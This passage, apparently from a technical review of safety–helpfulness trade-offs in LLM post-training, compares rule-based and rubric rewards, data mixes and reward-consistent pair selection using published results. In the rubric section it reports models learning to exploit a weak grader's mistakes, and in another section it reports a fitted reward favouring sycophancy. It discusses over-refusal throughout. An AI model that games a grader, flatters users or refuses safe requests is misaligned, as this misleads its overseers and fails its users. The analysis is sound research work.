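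Mu and colleagues argue that rule-based rewards avoid this problem. If the policy refuses a safe request during training, the grader detects the refusal and the total reward drops, whether or not anyone collected a similar example. This holds only if the request is labelled correctly and the rules are balanced. Points set by hand can create the same incentive to refuse as lopsided data. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a reward for models that read images. On ambiguous requests, a refusal earned 2 points and an answer 0.5. A second version lowered the refusal's score to −0.2. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), which uses rewards in the style of Mu and colleagues, gives a safe answer to a sensitive request 1.5 points and a safe refusal 0.5.

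### How much the rules contributed

The rule-trained and human-data models differed in more than their rewards. Each also had its own SFT examples, written by a model in one case and chosen or written by annotators in the other. Further runs on a smaller model, with automatic grading, help to separate these changes:

| Training of the smaller model | Safe replies | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
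| Helpfulness data only | 84.9% | 95.6% |
| Synthetic SFT examples, no rules | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| Rules, no synthetic SFT examples | 95.8% | 88.8% |
| Rules and synthetic SFT examples | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Rules with small hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| Rules with hand-set weights ten times larger | 98.6% | 87.7% |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% |
| Human safety data and rules | 96.2% | 91.7% |

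(The paper's appendix labels the two columns the other way round for these runs, which contradicts its own description of the results.)

The rules account for most of the gain in safety. Without the synthetic SFT examples, however, the rule-trained model refused 11% of safe requests instead of 6%, so the chosen data produced a good part of the low over-refusal rate that the paper attributes to its method. No run combined the synthetic examples with the human-data reward model, so it is unclear how much they would have helped a model trained that way.

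The researchers also set the weights by hand, giving the five classes of reply evenly spaced values from 1 for ideal to −1 for disallowed content, and then tried values ten times larger. Models trained with either set replied safely more often than the model trained with the fitted weights, but also refused more safe requests. With the larger values, the model was nearly as safe as the human-data model and had about half as many over-refusals. This comparison is better evidence for the rules than the F1 scores are, because the two models are similarly safe. However, the automatic grader uses the same statements as the training reward, which may favour the rule-trained models.

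The researchers also kept the rules the same and varied the ratio of prompts calling for hard refusals to prompts calling for compliance, which showed a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. As in the worked example, the ratio would not have affected an unlimited model that finished training, so these models evidently hadn't learned to treat each type of prompt independently. A larger share of self-harm prompts improved the style of soft refusals without harming the other measures.

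The prompt labels also differed, because annotators decided which type of reply each prompt should get for the human-data model, while an automatic system decided for the rule-trained one. Annotators agreed with only 85% of the automatic system's compliance labels, so the rules rewarded answers to some requests that annotators would have handled differently. Some of the difference between the two models may come from these labels.

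### Corrections, explicit rules and grader errors

Rules are easier to correct than human data when the policy changes or the labels turn out to be wrong. In one experiment, some annotators favoured replies to self-harm requests that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. Correcting this in the human data could mean relabelling many replies. With rules, the developer can lower the score of any soft refusal that lists specific resources and refit the rules' weights within minutes.

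The researchers also tested a reward model trained on outdated safety labels. Adding the rules to it reduced over-refusal by about 10 percentage points and slightly improved safety, without new labels from annotators.

The difference in speed is smaller than it first appears. Both methods require retraining the policy after a correction. The researchers found the refusal failure only after reinforcement learning, but they would probably have found it earlier if they had checked how the reward model scored refusals of safe requests. They ran such a check on the rules before training. Once they understood the failure, they repaired the human data with a short list of refusals and no new annotation.

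Rules also work only for behaviour that a developer can describe explicitly. OpenAI gives essay quality as an example of what is hard to put into rules. On safe requests, the rules mainly had to detect refusals and other obvious faults, while the helpfulness reward model judged the quality of the answer. When the researchers removed the helpfulness reward from the safety prompts, over-refusal on the smaller model rose from 6% to 9%. If people disagree about the right answer to a borderline prompt, someone has to settle the disagreement before anyone can write the rule. Mu and colleagues start from a policy that has already been decided.

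A precise rule can also enforce a poor preference consistently. Under the 2024 rules, a hard refusal could contain only a brief apology and a statement of inability. A refusal that offered a safe alternative would have lost points, although safe-completions training later rewarded such replies.

The grader is another source of error. Mu and colleagues warn that moving judgments from people to a language model reduces human supervision and may magnify the model's biases. A single grader may make the same mistake on every similar reply, while some of the mistakes made by different annotators cancel out. Smaller graders led to more over-refusal at about the same level of safety, so a poor grader's errors systematically shifted the balance towards refusing.

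### Rubric-based rewards since 2025

Later researchers extended the idea into rubric-based rewards, in which a model grades each reply on a list of written criteria and a formula combines the grades. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong test of whether the weights in such a reward control the balance between helpfulness and harm.

OpenAI's researchers used a language model to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, and kept 89 that were relevant to their experiments. The model they planned to train graded sample replies on each criterion and ranked the replies by how well they followed the whole constitution. The researchers fitted a linear reward to predict the rankings from the grades. They then raised the weights on four helpfulness criteria, such as treating the user as an intelligent adult, and left the other weights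 unchanged.

The new reward affected the model only by selecting its training data. Each of 1,000 harmful requests had up to four candidate replies: two from a public safety dataset, a toned-down version of the more harmful one, and a refusal. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the reply that the reward scored highest for each request. They changed the reward's weights between runs but kept the prompts, candidates and training settings the same. Any difference between the resulting models therefore came from the selected replies, apart from chance variation in single training runs.

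As the helpfulness weight rose, replies became both more helpful and more harmful. This happened in all three models tested (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) and extended to kinds of harmful request left out of training, such as requests for help with manipulation or insults. Gaebler and colleagues also varied the weights on liberal and conservative arguments, which moved the models' political lean but had little effect on harmfulness. However, raising the helpfulness weight made some models' answers more liberal, especially Gemma's when the reward strongly favoured conservative arguments.

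The rise in both values is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen requests where the more helpful reply was the less safe one. The experiment shows that a developer can move a model along the frontier by changing a few weights, but it does not show that rubrics push the frontier outward. The researchers also did not measure how often the model refused safe requests.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed a growing share of the preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the rubric barely changed. The rubric had a criterion for treating people differently by gender but none that recorded which gender a recommendation suited, so the fitted weights could barely represent the stereotype. Fitting rubric weights to labels can still go wrong. For Gemma,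 it gave a positive weight to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), even though the constitution discourages it.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) used a single rubric both as a reward and as a way to choose training data for agents, which are models that use software tools. The rubric covered tool use, the inputs given to tools, the final reply and helpfulness. In one version, it scored new attempts during reinforcement learning. In the other, it ranked 12 sampled attempts at each task, and the best and worst became a preference pair for DPO. For Qwen3-8B, the average failure rate on four safety tests fell from 52.7% to 15.9% with reinforcement learning and to 37.6% with DPO. Scores on a test of ordinary tool use fell from 83.7% to 79.5% with reinforcement learning and to 60.7% with DPO.

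Reinforcement learning clearly did better than DPO, but the comparison does not cleanly show that rewards work better than data, because reinforcement learning used new attempts throughout training while DPO used a fixed set of pairs. All the pairs came from Qwen3-8B, and the two other models stopped using tools properly altogether when trained with DPO. The learning rate may have caused this failure, since Loye and colleagues used the same rate for both methods and it was several times higher than is usual for DPO.

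Other comparisons between rubrics and preference data have had mixed results. *QA-LIGN* (Dineen et al., 2025) found that a rubric-based reward balanced safety and helpfulness better than DPO or reinforcement learning with leading reward models, after equal amounts of training. The model trained with the rubric-based reward had an over-refusal rate of 0.67%. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on preference data was better at judging safety. The paper's rubric-based judge scored 82.8 and 72.4 on the safety sections of two benchmarks, while Skywork, a reward model trained on preference pairs that included a dedicated safety set, scored 95.7 and 96.7.

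Grader errors can also become more serious as training goes on. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models check the grades. With a weak grader on the medical questions, the checkers unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned credits at the start of training and 65% by the end. With a strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained with the weak grader had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes, for example by getting credit for meeting only half of a two-part criterion.

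A strong grader did not solve the whole problem. On the medical questions, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and only 9% covered errors or things to avoid. A more accurate grader can't correct this imbalance because it still applies only the criteria in the rubric.

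## Meta's and Alibaba's mixes of harmful, borderline and ordinary requests

Meta set the balance in Llama 3, its 2024 family of open models, mostly by choosing examples. It post-trained the models with SFT, DPO and rejection sampling, in which the developer samples several replies to a prompt and keeps the best. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta avoided more complex reinforcement learning algorithms because they tend to be less stable and harder to scale. It therefore adjusted the data mix instead of a reward weight, as other developers would.

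### Adversarial and borderline examples in Llama 3

Meta had already tested the effect of safety data on Llama 2 in 2023 by training models on increasing amounts of it while keeping the helpfulness data fixed. The models became safer and their average helpfulness hardly changed, but they refused more borderline prompts. For Llama 3, Meta again combined all its helpfulness and safety data, but also added a set of borderline examples.

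The adversarial examples range from plain requests for harm, such as how to hack voting machines for a favoured candidate, to elaborate jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safety training). Each comes with a safe reply. If these were the only safety examples, a model could fit them by refusing anything that sounded similar. The borderline examples use similar language but come with helpful replies, so training on them discourages such refusals. One of Meta's borderline prompts asks how to "steal the spotlight" from a best friend. The safety data for OpenAI's model that refused everything lacked this kind of contrast and made up only 1% of its reward model's training set.

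Meta compared mixes by training a model on each one and measuring the model's violation rate (how often it gives unsafe replies) and over-refusal rate. Meta's internal tests contain over 4,000 prompts for each language or capability.

The ratio of adversarial to borderline examples mattered a great deal. Meta used a higher share of borderline examples in the more challenging risk areas. It also included both kinds in the preference pairs for DPO, and ran further experiments to find the best ratio of adversarial, borderline and helpfulness examples for these pairs.

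Besides adjusting the proportions, Meta worked to improve the quality of its safety data, which it found more important than the quantity because human annotators made errors on the subtler policies. Its team checked labels with AI tools, rewrote older replies to fit a guideline on the tone of refusals, and used other models to generate new attacks. English safety data transferred poorly to some other languages, so the team added adversarial and borderline examples for each language while tracking how often the model gave unsafe replies and how often it refused harmless requests.

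In Meta's own tests, the largest Llama 3 model had a much lower violation rate than a competing open model but refused more safe requests. Outsiders can't reproduce this comparison because Meta kept the tests private and didn't name the competitors.

### Why the 8B model needed more safety data

Meta plotted a range of mixes for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The smaller model needed a larger share of safety data to become about as safe as the larger one, and it had a worse balance between violations and over-refusals. Meta's explanation is that larger models are better at distinguishing adversarial prompts from borderline ones. Anthropic had found a similar effect of size in its reward models in 2022.

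This matches the worked example, where the model cannot tell the car-thief prompt from its harmless look-alike, so a larger share of harmful prompts makes it more cautious about both. The plot does not prove this explanation, because a small model may also learn less from each safety example.

Meta settled on different safety mixes for different model sizes. Its description of the experiment doesn't include the proportions, so other developers can copy the procedure but not the mix.

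### Alibaba's three kinds of safety data

Meta separated safety examples by whether the right reply was to refuse or to answer. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrate RLHF*, a study from Alibaba and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, separated harmful examples by what makes them risky:

- Explicit harmful content without bad intent. A user has read good reviews of phenazepam, a sedative, and asks about trying it.
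- Hidden harmful intent without explicit harmful content. A user insults everyone from some region and invites the model to agree.
- Both together.

They argue that the first kind mainly tests a model's knowledge. A model that has never learned what phenazepam is may recommend it as an ordinary medicine, and examples of good replies about other drugs won't supply the missing fact. The second kind mainly tests a model's behavior, which post-training can change.

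The distinction may also explain why extra safety data can increase refusals. Acetaminophen is a common painkiller and acetomorphine is heroin. A model that does not know which is which can fit the safety examples well by refusing to discuss either. Tan and colleagues call such a model "over safe", as opposed to "truly safe". Their main results do not include an over-refusal rate, so they are better evidence of the loss of general ability than of the rise in refusals.

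Adding more safety data caused a large loss of general ability. Llama 3 8B was trained with ordinary DPO on about 260,000 general examples mixed with varying amounts of safety data. With 20,000 safety examples, its average score on twelve tests of general ability stayed at 67.3%. With 60,000, the average fell to 59.8%, and all twelve scores dropped. School mathematics fell from 82.2% to 72.7%.

Few school mathematics problems resemble dangerous requests, so refusals alone probably don't explain the drop. Both runs used the same amount of general data, but its share fell from 93% to 81%, and the longer run may have moved the model further from its starting point. A run with 40,000 extra ordinary examples in place of the safety data would have shown whether the kind of data or the amount of training caused the drop.

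Adding more safety data can also make a model less safe. *GR-SAP* (2026) describes fine-tuning OLMo 2 and Llama 3 on ordinary tasks with a share of safety data between 0% and 30%. A share of 10% worked best. When Llama 3 was trained on school mathematics, its harmfulness score on one set of jailbreaks rose from 0.86% to 8.07% as the share approached 30%. In *DataRx* (2026), a larger share of safety examples from the public dataset BeaverTails also made models less safe, which the paper attributes to noisy examples. Where safety did improve, over-refusal usually rose too.

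The wording of the replies also affects over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety examples that contain a statement of refusal with examples that only give the reasons against complying. Training on the reasons alone led to less over-refusal at every dataset size tested, from 256 to 2,048 examples.

### Separating the selected data from the changed loss

To find a smaller mix, Tan and colleagues fixed the number of hidden-intent examples at 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 and raised the number of explicit ones from zero to 100,000. Adding explicit examples improved safety on both kinds of prompt at first, but later only on explicit prompts. Using more than 3,000 hidden-intent examples helped little, while adding 1,000 examples that combined both kinds helped further. Their final mix therefore had 10,000 explicit examples, 3,000 with hidden intent and 1,000 that combined the two.

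After training on these 14,000 examples, Llama 3 8B gave safe replies 90.2% of the time, compared with 77.6% after ordinary DPO on 60,000 examples. This is the paper's main result, but it was measured on Bal-Safe, a private set of 10,000 difficult prompts from an Alibaba search app. On the two public test sets, the model trained on 60,000 examples was slightly safer, scoring 99.3% to 98.2% on BeaverTails and 95.2% to 93.5% on prompts from WildChat. The smaller mix's clearest advantage, which held on every test, was that it preserved the model's general ability.

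The method also changed the DPO loss. Human annotators score the parts of each reply, and training uses only the high-scoring parts of the preferred reply and the low-scoring parts of the rejected one. If the rejected reply is a manual for stealing cars, the loss includes the dangerous steps and leaves out the polite introduction. In effect, each part of a reply gets a loss weight of one or zero.

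An ablation on Qwen2-7B, one of Alibaba's own models, makes it possible to separate the new loss from the selected data. Its results fit alongside those of the main experiment:

| Training of Qwen2-7B | Safety examples | Safe replies on Bal-Safe | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 54.5% | 79.5% |
| Ordinary DPO | 20,000 | 69.9% | 79.3% |
| Ordinary DPO | 60,000 | 76.6% | 71.0% |
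| Ordinary DPO, selected mix | 14,000 | 75.3% | 80.3% |
| Changed loss, selected mix | 14,000 | 90.2% | 80.4% |

With ordinary DPO, training on the selected mix made the model about as safe as training on 60,000 examples, without the drop in general ability. Changing the loss function then added 15 points of safety, which accounts for the method's lead over ordinary DPO. Nobody trained a model on 14,000 randomly chosen safety examples, so the benefit of the three-way selection remains uncertain. Some of it may come from using less safety data.

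The size of the effect from changing the loss is also uncertain. The changed loss added 15 points on Bal-Safe, but only 2 to 9 points on separate tests of the three kinds of prompt.

Prompts with explicit harmful content remained the hardest. The full method raised the share of safe replies to them from 56.9% to only 72.9%, while the share for prompts with hidden intent rose from 64.9% to 96.3%. When the researchers let the model look up information and review its own answer, the score for explicit content rose to 90.1%. This supports their claim that the model lacked knowledge, although the self-review may also have contributed to the gain.

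A high score here also means agreement with Alibaba's policy. In one of the paper's examples, a user afraid of someone taking drugs on the way to work asks how to stay safe, but describes the person with a racial slur. The reply marked as safe refuses without giving any advice. In another, a user asks what happened in Beijing in the 1980s, and the reply marked as safe leaves out a politically sensitive event. Other developers might count both replies as failures. Training on the mix teaches the model such judgments, whatever the proportions of harmful, borderline and ordinary requests.

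### Olmo 3, where the data are public

The Allen Institute for AI published the training data for its Olmo 3 models along with the weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists three sources of safety prompts, which make up about 5% of the SFT data and 10% of the DPO data for the version that answers without long reasoning. The reinforcement learning data have no safety category.

The team tested the safety data in two ways. For SFT, they added up to 100,000 safety examples to a base mix of 100,000 and trained the older OLMo 2 on it. For DPO, they removed the safety prompts from a base mix and trained a development version of Olmo 3:

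| Mix | General average | Coding | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, base mix | 29.0 | 23.2 | 61.7 |
| SFT, safety data added | 27.0 | 14.0 | 56.0 |
| DPO, base mix | 54.3 | 68.5 | 79.3 |
| DPO, safety prompts removed | 51.0 | 51.0 | 74.7 |

Coding scores fell when safety data was added at one stage and when it was removed at the other, DPO. The DPO result is weak evidence about safety data in particular, because removing any of the seven kinds of prompt lowered the coding score. Even increasing the share of coding prompts lowered it, to 51.7. These tables contain no safety or over-refusal scores, so they show only how the safety data affected general ability.

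Safety scores do exist for the finished models after each stage of training. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests disguised by jailbreak techniques and harmless requests written in the same style:

| Model and stage | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, after SFT | 80.9% | 11.9% |
| After DPO | 72.5% | 3.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.1% | 2.0% |
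| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, after SFT | 83.5% | 13.1% |
| After DPO | 51.5% | 0.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60.5% | 1.2% |

DPO made both models less cautious, although safety prompts were twice as common in the DPO data as in the SFT data. This is probably because the preferred reply in much of the DPO data came from Qwen3 32B, which refused only 25.7% of these harmful requests and 0.7% of the harmless ones. The rejected reply came from a far weaker model, because the team wanted pairs that differed in capability. The number of safety prompts is therefore a poor predictor of how cautious a model will become unless the replies are also known.

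The balance can shift even when the mix stays the same. The team first released Olmo 3 Think 32B, a reasoning model, after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the run on the same data to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 25.6% to 71.7%, and refusals of harmless ones from 0.3% to 7.7%. A mix that gives the right balance at one point in training may therefore not give it later.

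### Tuning a mix by repeated training

In practice, a developer trains a model on a proposed mix, plots the two error rates, then adjusts the mix and trains again. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes several rounds of this for a small Brazilian Portuguese model. The developers increased their harmful prompts from 50 to 465, which produced 1,539 refusal examples, but kept the number of general examples the same. The share of general examples therefore fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the share fixed most of the problem. The next model still refused some requests about helping a friend in crisis, so the developers added more helpful examples and repeated the best crisis examples, which fixed this.

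Such quick checks can mislead. The developers used only 34 prompts to measure over-refusal between rounds, so a single refusal changes the rate by about three percentage points. They later used 184 prompts and trained six more models that differed only in the share of general data.

A more systematic search takes more runs. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) first narrowed the number of safety examples to three candidates, then tried each with five amounts of over-refusal data. These 15 combinations led to a mix of 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 over-refusal examples. Trying every combination of five amounts for each of Alibaba's three kinds of safety data would take 125 runs, whereas trying five values of a single reward weight takes five.

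A full search for the best mix is impractical for large models. The Olmo team designed nine DPO mixes by intuition and compared them with near-uniform sampling. For reinforcement learning, they tuned a mix on the 7B reasoning model and reused it for the 32B model because they lacked the time and computing power to tune it again. Meta's results suggest that reusing a safety mix this way is risky, since the best proportions depend on model size.

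Changing a reward weight also requires another round of training and evaluation. Dai and colleagues needed seven runs to test seven fixed weights. A run may also take more compute, because reinforcement learning generates new replies throughout training. The first such run for the 7B Olmo reasoning model took about 15 days, and it still took six with a later version of the software. The developer saves effort mainly by searching over one number and not having to write new examples, but must already have a grader for each value.

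Alibaba's later work shows that changing the reward can greatly change how often a model refuses, even without borderline examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B with harmful prompts only. Without step-by-step reasoning, the original model refused 12.9% of requests. Training with a reward for safety alone raised this to 96.6%, while training with a hybrid reward lowered it to 5.3%. The hybrid reward still increased the share of safe replies from 47.5% to 86.5% on one measure and from 64.7% to 98.1% on another. About 90% of the test prompts were harmful and the refusal rates appear to cover all of them, so the fall to 5.3% mostly means that the model replied safely without refusing.

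A separate filter lets a developer adjust the balance without retraining the model. Meta released Llama Guard 3, a classifier that can check prompts, replies or both. In English, checking only the replies of the largest Llama 3 model cut violations by 75% and raised over-refusals by 25%. Checking both cut violations by 86% but doubled over-refusals. Developers can also switch the filter on for some kinds of harm and off for others, which no single data mix or reward weight allows after training.

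## Keeping only the examples on which both values agree

Meta and Alibaba decided how many examples of each kind to include. A developer can also select example by example, discarding every preference pair that favours one value at the expense of another. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, call a pair reward-consistent if the chosen reply scores higher than the rejected one on every value:

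$$r_j(x,y_c) > r_j(x,y_r) \quad \text{for every value } j.$$

Here $r_j$ is the score from a reward model for value $j$. One of the paper's examples is a question about whether siblings should be allowed to marry:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| "No", with genetic and legal reasons | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| A note on past customs, with mild advice against it | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| "No", without reasons | 0.4 | 1.0 |

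The reasoned "no" is more helpful and more harmless than the note on customs, so that pair passes. Both are more helpful but less harmless than the bare "no", so neither forms a consistent pair with it. Xu and colleagues found that 60% of pairs in HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, fail the test for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### The gradient argument

Xu and colleagues support the test with an argument about two extensions of DPO, which train on pairs chosen for one value while also taking a second into account. For one pair, the loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$, with

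$$z = \frac{\beta}{w_1}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right] - \frac{w_2}{w_1}\big[r_2(x,y_c) - r_2(x,y_r)\big].$$

The weights on the two values are $w_1$ and $w_2$, and $r_2$ is the reward model for the second value. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\frac{\beta}{w_1}\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big].$$

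The second value enters only through $\sigma(-z)$, so it changes the size of the training step but not its direction. With equal weights at the start of training, the first bracket in $z$ is zero, and $\sigma(-z)$ is 0.5 if the two replies score the same on the second value. It rises to 0.73 if the chosen reply leads by one point on that value and falls to 0.27 if it trails by one point. When the chosen reply trails, the gradient added by the second value points against the gradient of the first, which the paper calls a conflict.

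This result is narrower than the paper's claim that consistent pairs ensure improvement on every value. It concerns only the step on a single pair, and that step also changes the model's replies to other prompts. With three or more values, even the result about step size no longer holds, because the step depends on the weighted sum of the other gaps. With equal weights, a chosen reply that leads by two points on one of the other values and trails by one point on another still gets a larger step. Ordinary DPO, which most of the experiments use, has no term for a second value. Support for the test therefore depends on the experiments.

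### Training on consistent or conflicting pairs

Xu and colleagues used DPO to train a Llama 3 SFT model for harmlessness, then trained it for helpfulness on three versions of UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset. The harmless rate below is the share of harmless replies to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The win rate compares the model's replies to ordinary instructions with the SFT model's, with GPT-4o as judge.

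| Helpfulness training | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Conflicting pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

(The paper's appendix names HelpSteer2 as the dataset, but the figures match its UltraFeedback results.)

Training on the consistent pairs preserved harmlessness but produced only a fifth of the helpfulness gain from training on all the pairs. The resulting model still lost to the SFT model more often than it won. Its harmless rate rose by 0.6 points, or about three of AdvBench's 520 prompts, which is too few to count as an improvement.

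The smaller amount of data may explain part of this. A model trained on fewer pairs changes less, which by itself would preserve harmlessness and limit the gain in helpfulness. Training on a random subset of the same size would have shown how much this matters. But dataset size cannot explain the result for conflicting pairs, because they are also only part of the dataset and did more damage than the whole.

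### Sampling new replies to recover helpfulness

To get more consistent pairs, the researchers sampled eight new replies to each prompt and added the original two, which gives 45 possible pairs. Reward models scored every reply on both values. The researchers discarded the inconsistent pairs and kept the one with the largest gap in helpfulness. They compared this with the original pairs, and with a mixture of the original pairs and the earlier harmlessness data:

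| Helpfulness training data | UltraFeedback: harmless | UltraFeedback: helpful | HelpSteer2: harmless | HelpSteer2: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% | 71.2% | 60.2% |
| Original pairs and harmlessness data | 76.5% | 63.7% | 83.3% | 52.1% |
| New consistent pairs | 84.4% | 71.1% | 84.2% | 62.9% |

On UltraFeedback, the new pairs gave almost all the helpfulness of the original pairs and lowered the harmless rate by 6 points instead of 34.

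An ablation on HelpSteer2 helps separate the effects of the new replies and the consistency test. When the researchers chose the pair with the largest helpfulness gap and skipped the test, the model scored 70.0% for harmlessness and 69.6% for helpfulness. Its helpfulness was 9 points higher than with training on the original pairs, and its harmlessness was about the same. Adding the test raised harmlessness by 14 points and lowered helpfulness by 7. The new replies therefore improved the trade-off between the two values, and the test mostly shifted the balance toward harmlessness. Choosing the largest gap also mattered, because picking a consistent pair at random gave 86.7% for harmlessness but only 55.0% for helpfulness.

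AdvBench contains only harmful requests and the helpfulness test only ordinary ones, so these scores don't measure how a model handles borderline prompts. A model could do well on both and still refuse to answer a shop owner's question about shoplifting.

### The rewards behind the selection

Xu and colleagues call their method data-centric, and its last step is plain DPO with no extra loss. But a developer who uses it still has to design a reward. Reward models decide which pairs pass, and when the model learns both values at once, the developer ranks the surviving pairs by the gap in a weighted sum, $w_1r_1 + w_2r_2$. Changing the weights changes the resulting model:

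| Weight on harmlessness | Weight on helpfulness | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 97.5% | 71.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 96.3% | 77.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 93.8% | 78.8% |

The weighted sum also accounts for most of the gain in safety. DPO on the original mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs gave a harmless rate of 56.2% and a win rate of 71.1%. Sampling new replies and ranking them by the weighted sum, without the consistency test, gave 94.0% and 70.1%. Adding the test raised these to 96.3% and 77.0%. The test therefore improved both values, but 38 of the 40 points gained in harmlessness came without it. The test made a larger difference on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, raising the harmless rate from 53.5% to 66.5%.

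Xu and colleagues also used a weighted average of the scores as the reward in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. This gave 90.2% and 74.0%, so using the scores to select data worked better than using them as a reward. This is only one comparison, though, and reinforcement learning results depend heavily on tuning.

The choice of reward model made little difference. Across four reward models trained on different data, the harmless rate on the HelpSteer2 task ranged from 83% to 87% and the win rate from 62% to 63%. The method uses only the order of the replies' scores on each value, so small errors in the scores often don't affect the result.

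### What the discarded pairs would have taught

In the worked example, the full answer to the car-thief request is more helpful and more harmful than the partial answer, which is more helpful and more harmful than the refusal. The two values therefore conflict on every pair of these replies, and the test discards them all. Suppose the model can also give a muddled outline with a helpfulness of 0.4 and a harm of 0.5. The values then agree on only one pair, the partial answer and the muddled outline. Training on that pair teaches the model to prefer the clearer outline, but the loss contains no term that compares an outline with a manual or a refusal.

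For any prompt, two replies can form a consistent pair only if one beats the other on both values. Training on consistent pairs can therefore teach a model to avoid replies that are worse on both values, but how it handles conflicts between the values depends on its starting point and how it generalises. This may be why the model in the first experiment stayed so close to the harmlessness-trained model it came from. It also fits the SafeDPO experiments, where relabelling conflicting pairs to favour the safe reply made the model much safer than discarding them did.

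Xu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adding back a small share of inconsistent pairs, limited to those that fail the test by less than one point. On UltraFeedback the results were:

| Inconsistent pairs added | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 71.1% |
| 5% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| 10% | 82.1% | 73.0% |
| 20% | 75.0% | 74.3% |

Adding 5–10% gives the model some examples of a trade-off, with a small loss of harmlessness. These pairs come from the original helpfulness data, so the more helpful reply is presumably the preferred one in each. The developer is in effect accepting that loss in return for more help, and the share of added pairs works much like a reward weight. The data still excludes large conflicts, such as the choice between the full answer and the refusal.

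The developer can also choose which values have to agree. In an experiment that added truthfulness as a third value, training on data where all three values agreed gave a harmless rate of 62.1% and a helpfulness win rate of 76.1%. Dropping the helpfulness requirement raised the harmless rate to 72.3% and lowered the win rate to 72.9%. Dropping the harmlessness requirement instead lowered the harmless rate to 55.2% and raised the win rate to 77.9%. Truthfulness barely changed. Choosing which values must agree therefore also sets priorities among them, although the test looks like a neutral check on data quality.

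### Agreement in other data, and the limits of the prompts

In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with helpfulness, factuality and conciseness instead of harmlessness. Three graders scored each reply from 1 to 10. A reply entered the training set as a good example if all three gave it at least 7, and as a bad one if none gave it more than 4, as long as the three scores were also close together. Only 1,871 of 54,236 replies qualified.

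This study has the size-matched controls that the reward-consistency experiment lacked. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, Mistral 7B scored 7.41 before training and 7.50 after training on the selected replies. Training on 1,871 random replies gave 7.10, and training on the same number selected by the helpfulness grader alone gave 7.18. Agreement therefore helped, but selecting with just the three graders gave only 7.24. Most of the gain appeared after a fourth grader adjusted the scores for reasoning flaws, which shrank the set by only 172 replies. On Llama 3.1 8B, training on the selected data lowered the score slightly, from 7.85 to 7.80. The Mistral model also got worse at mathematics, perhaps because the conciseness grader gave long derivations low scores.

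When Yao and colleagues changed the grader or its instructions, the new selection overlapped with the original by only 71–85%, yet the MT-Bench scores stayed between 7.45 and 7.48. This could reassure a developer, but it also means that two developers who follow the same rule may train on noticeably different examples without seeing a difference in their scores.

A separate objection is that some prompts leave little room for a reply that is both helpful and harmless. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, sampled 16, 32 and 64 replies to each prompt and trained on the best and worst. At every sample size, the harmless rate was above 99%, but the helpfulness win rate stayed at 53–54%, and over 30% of replies to prompts written to test safety got the lowest helpfulness grade. Some of this ceiling is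 correct behaviour, since a refusal of a truly harmful request should score low on a scale that measures how much help the user got.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to rewrite the prompts. A language model merges a safety prompt with an ordinary request, and they keep the merged prompts to which the model gives both safe and unsafe replies. Replacing the pure safety data with 5,856 of these gave a harmless rate of 96.5% and a win rate of 79.1%. They did not include reward consistency among their baselines, but it had scored 96.3% and 77.0% in what appears to be the same test. The small difference suggests that improving the prompts and improving the selection of examples are alternative ways to get similar results. Nobody has published a test that combines them, so it is unknown whether the gains add up.

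### Filtering, labelling and weighting

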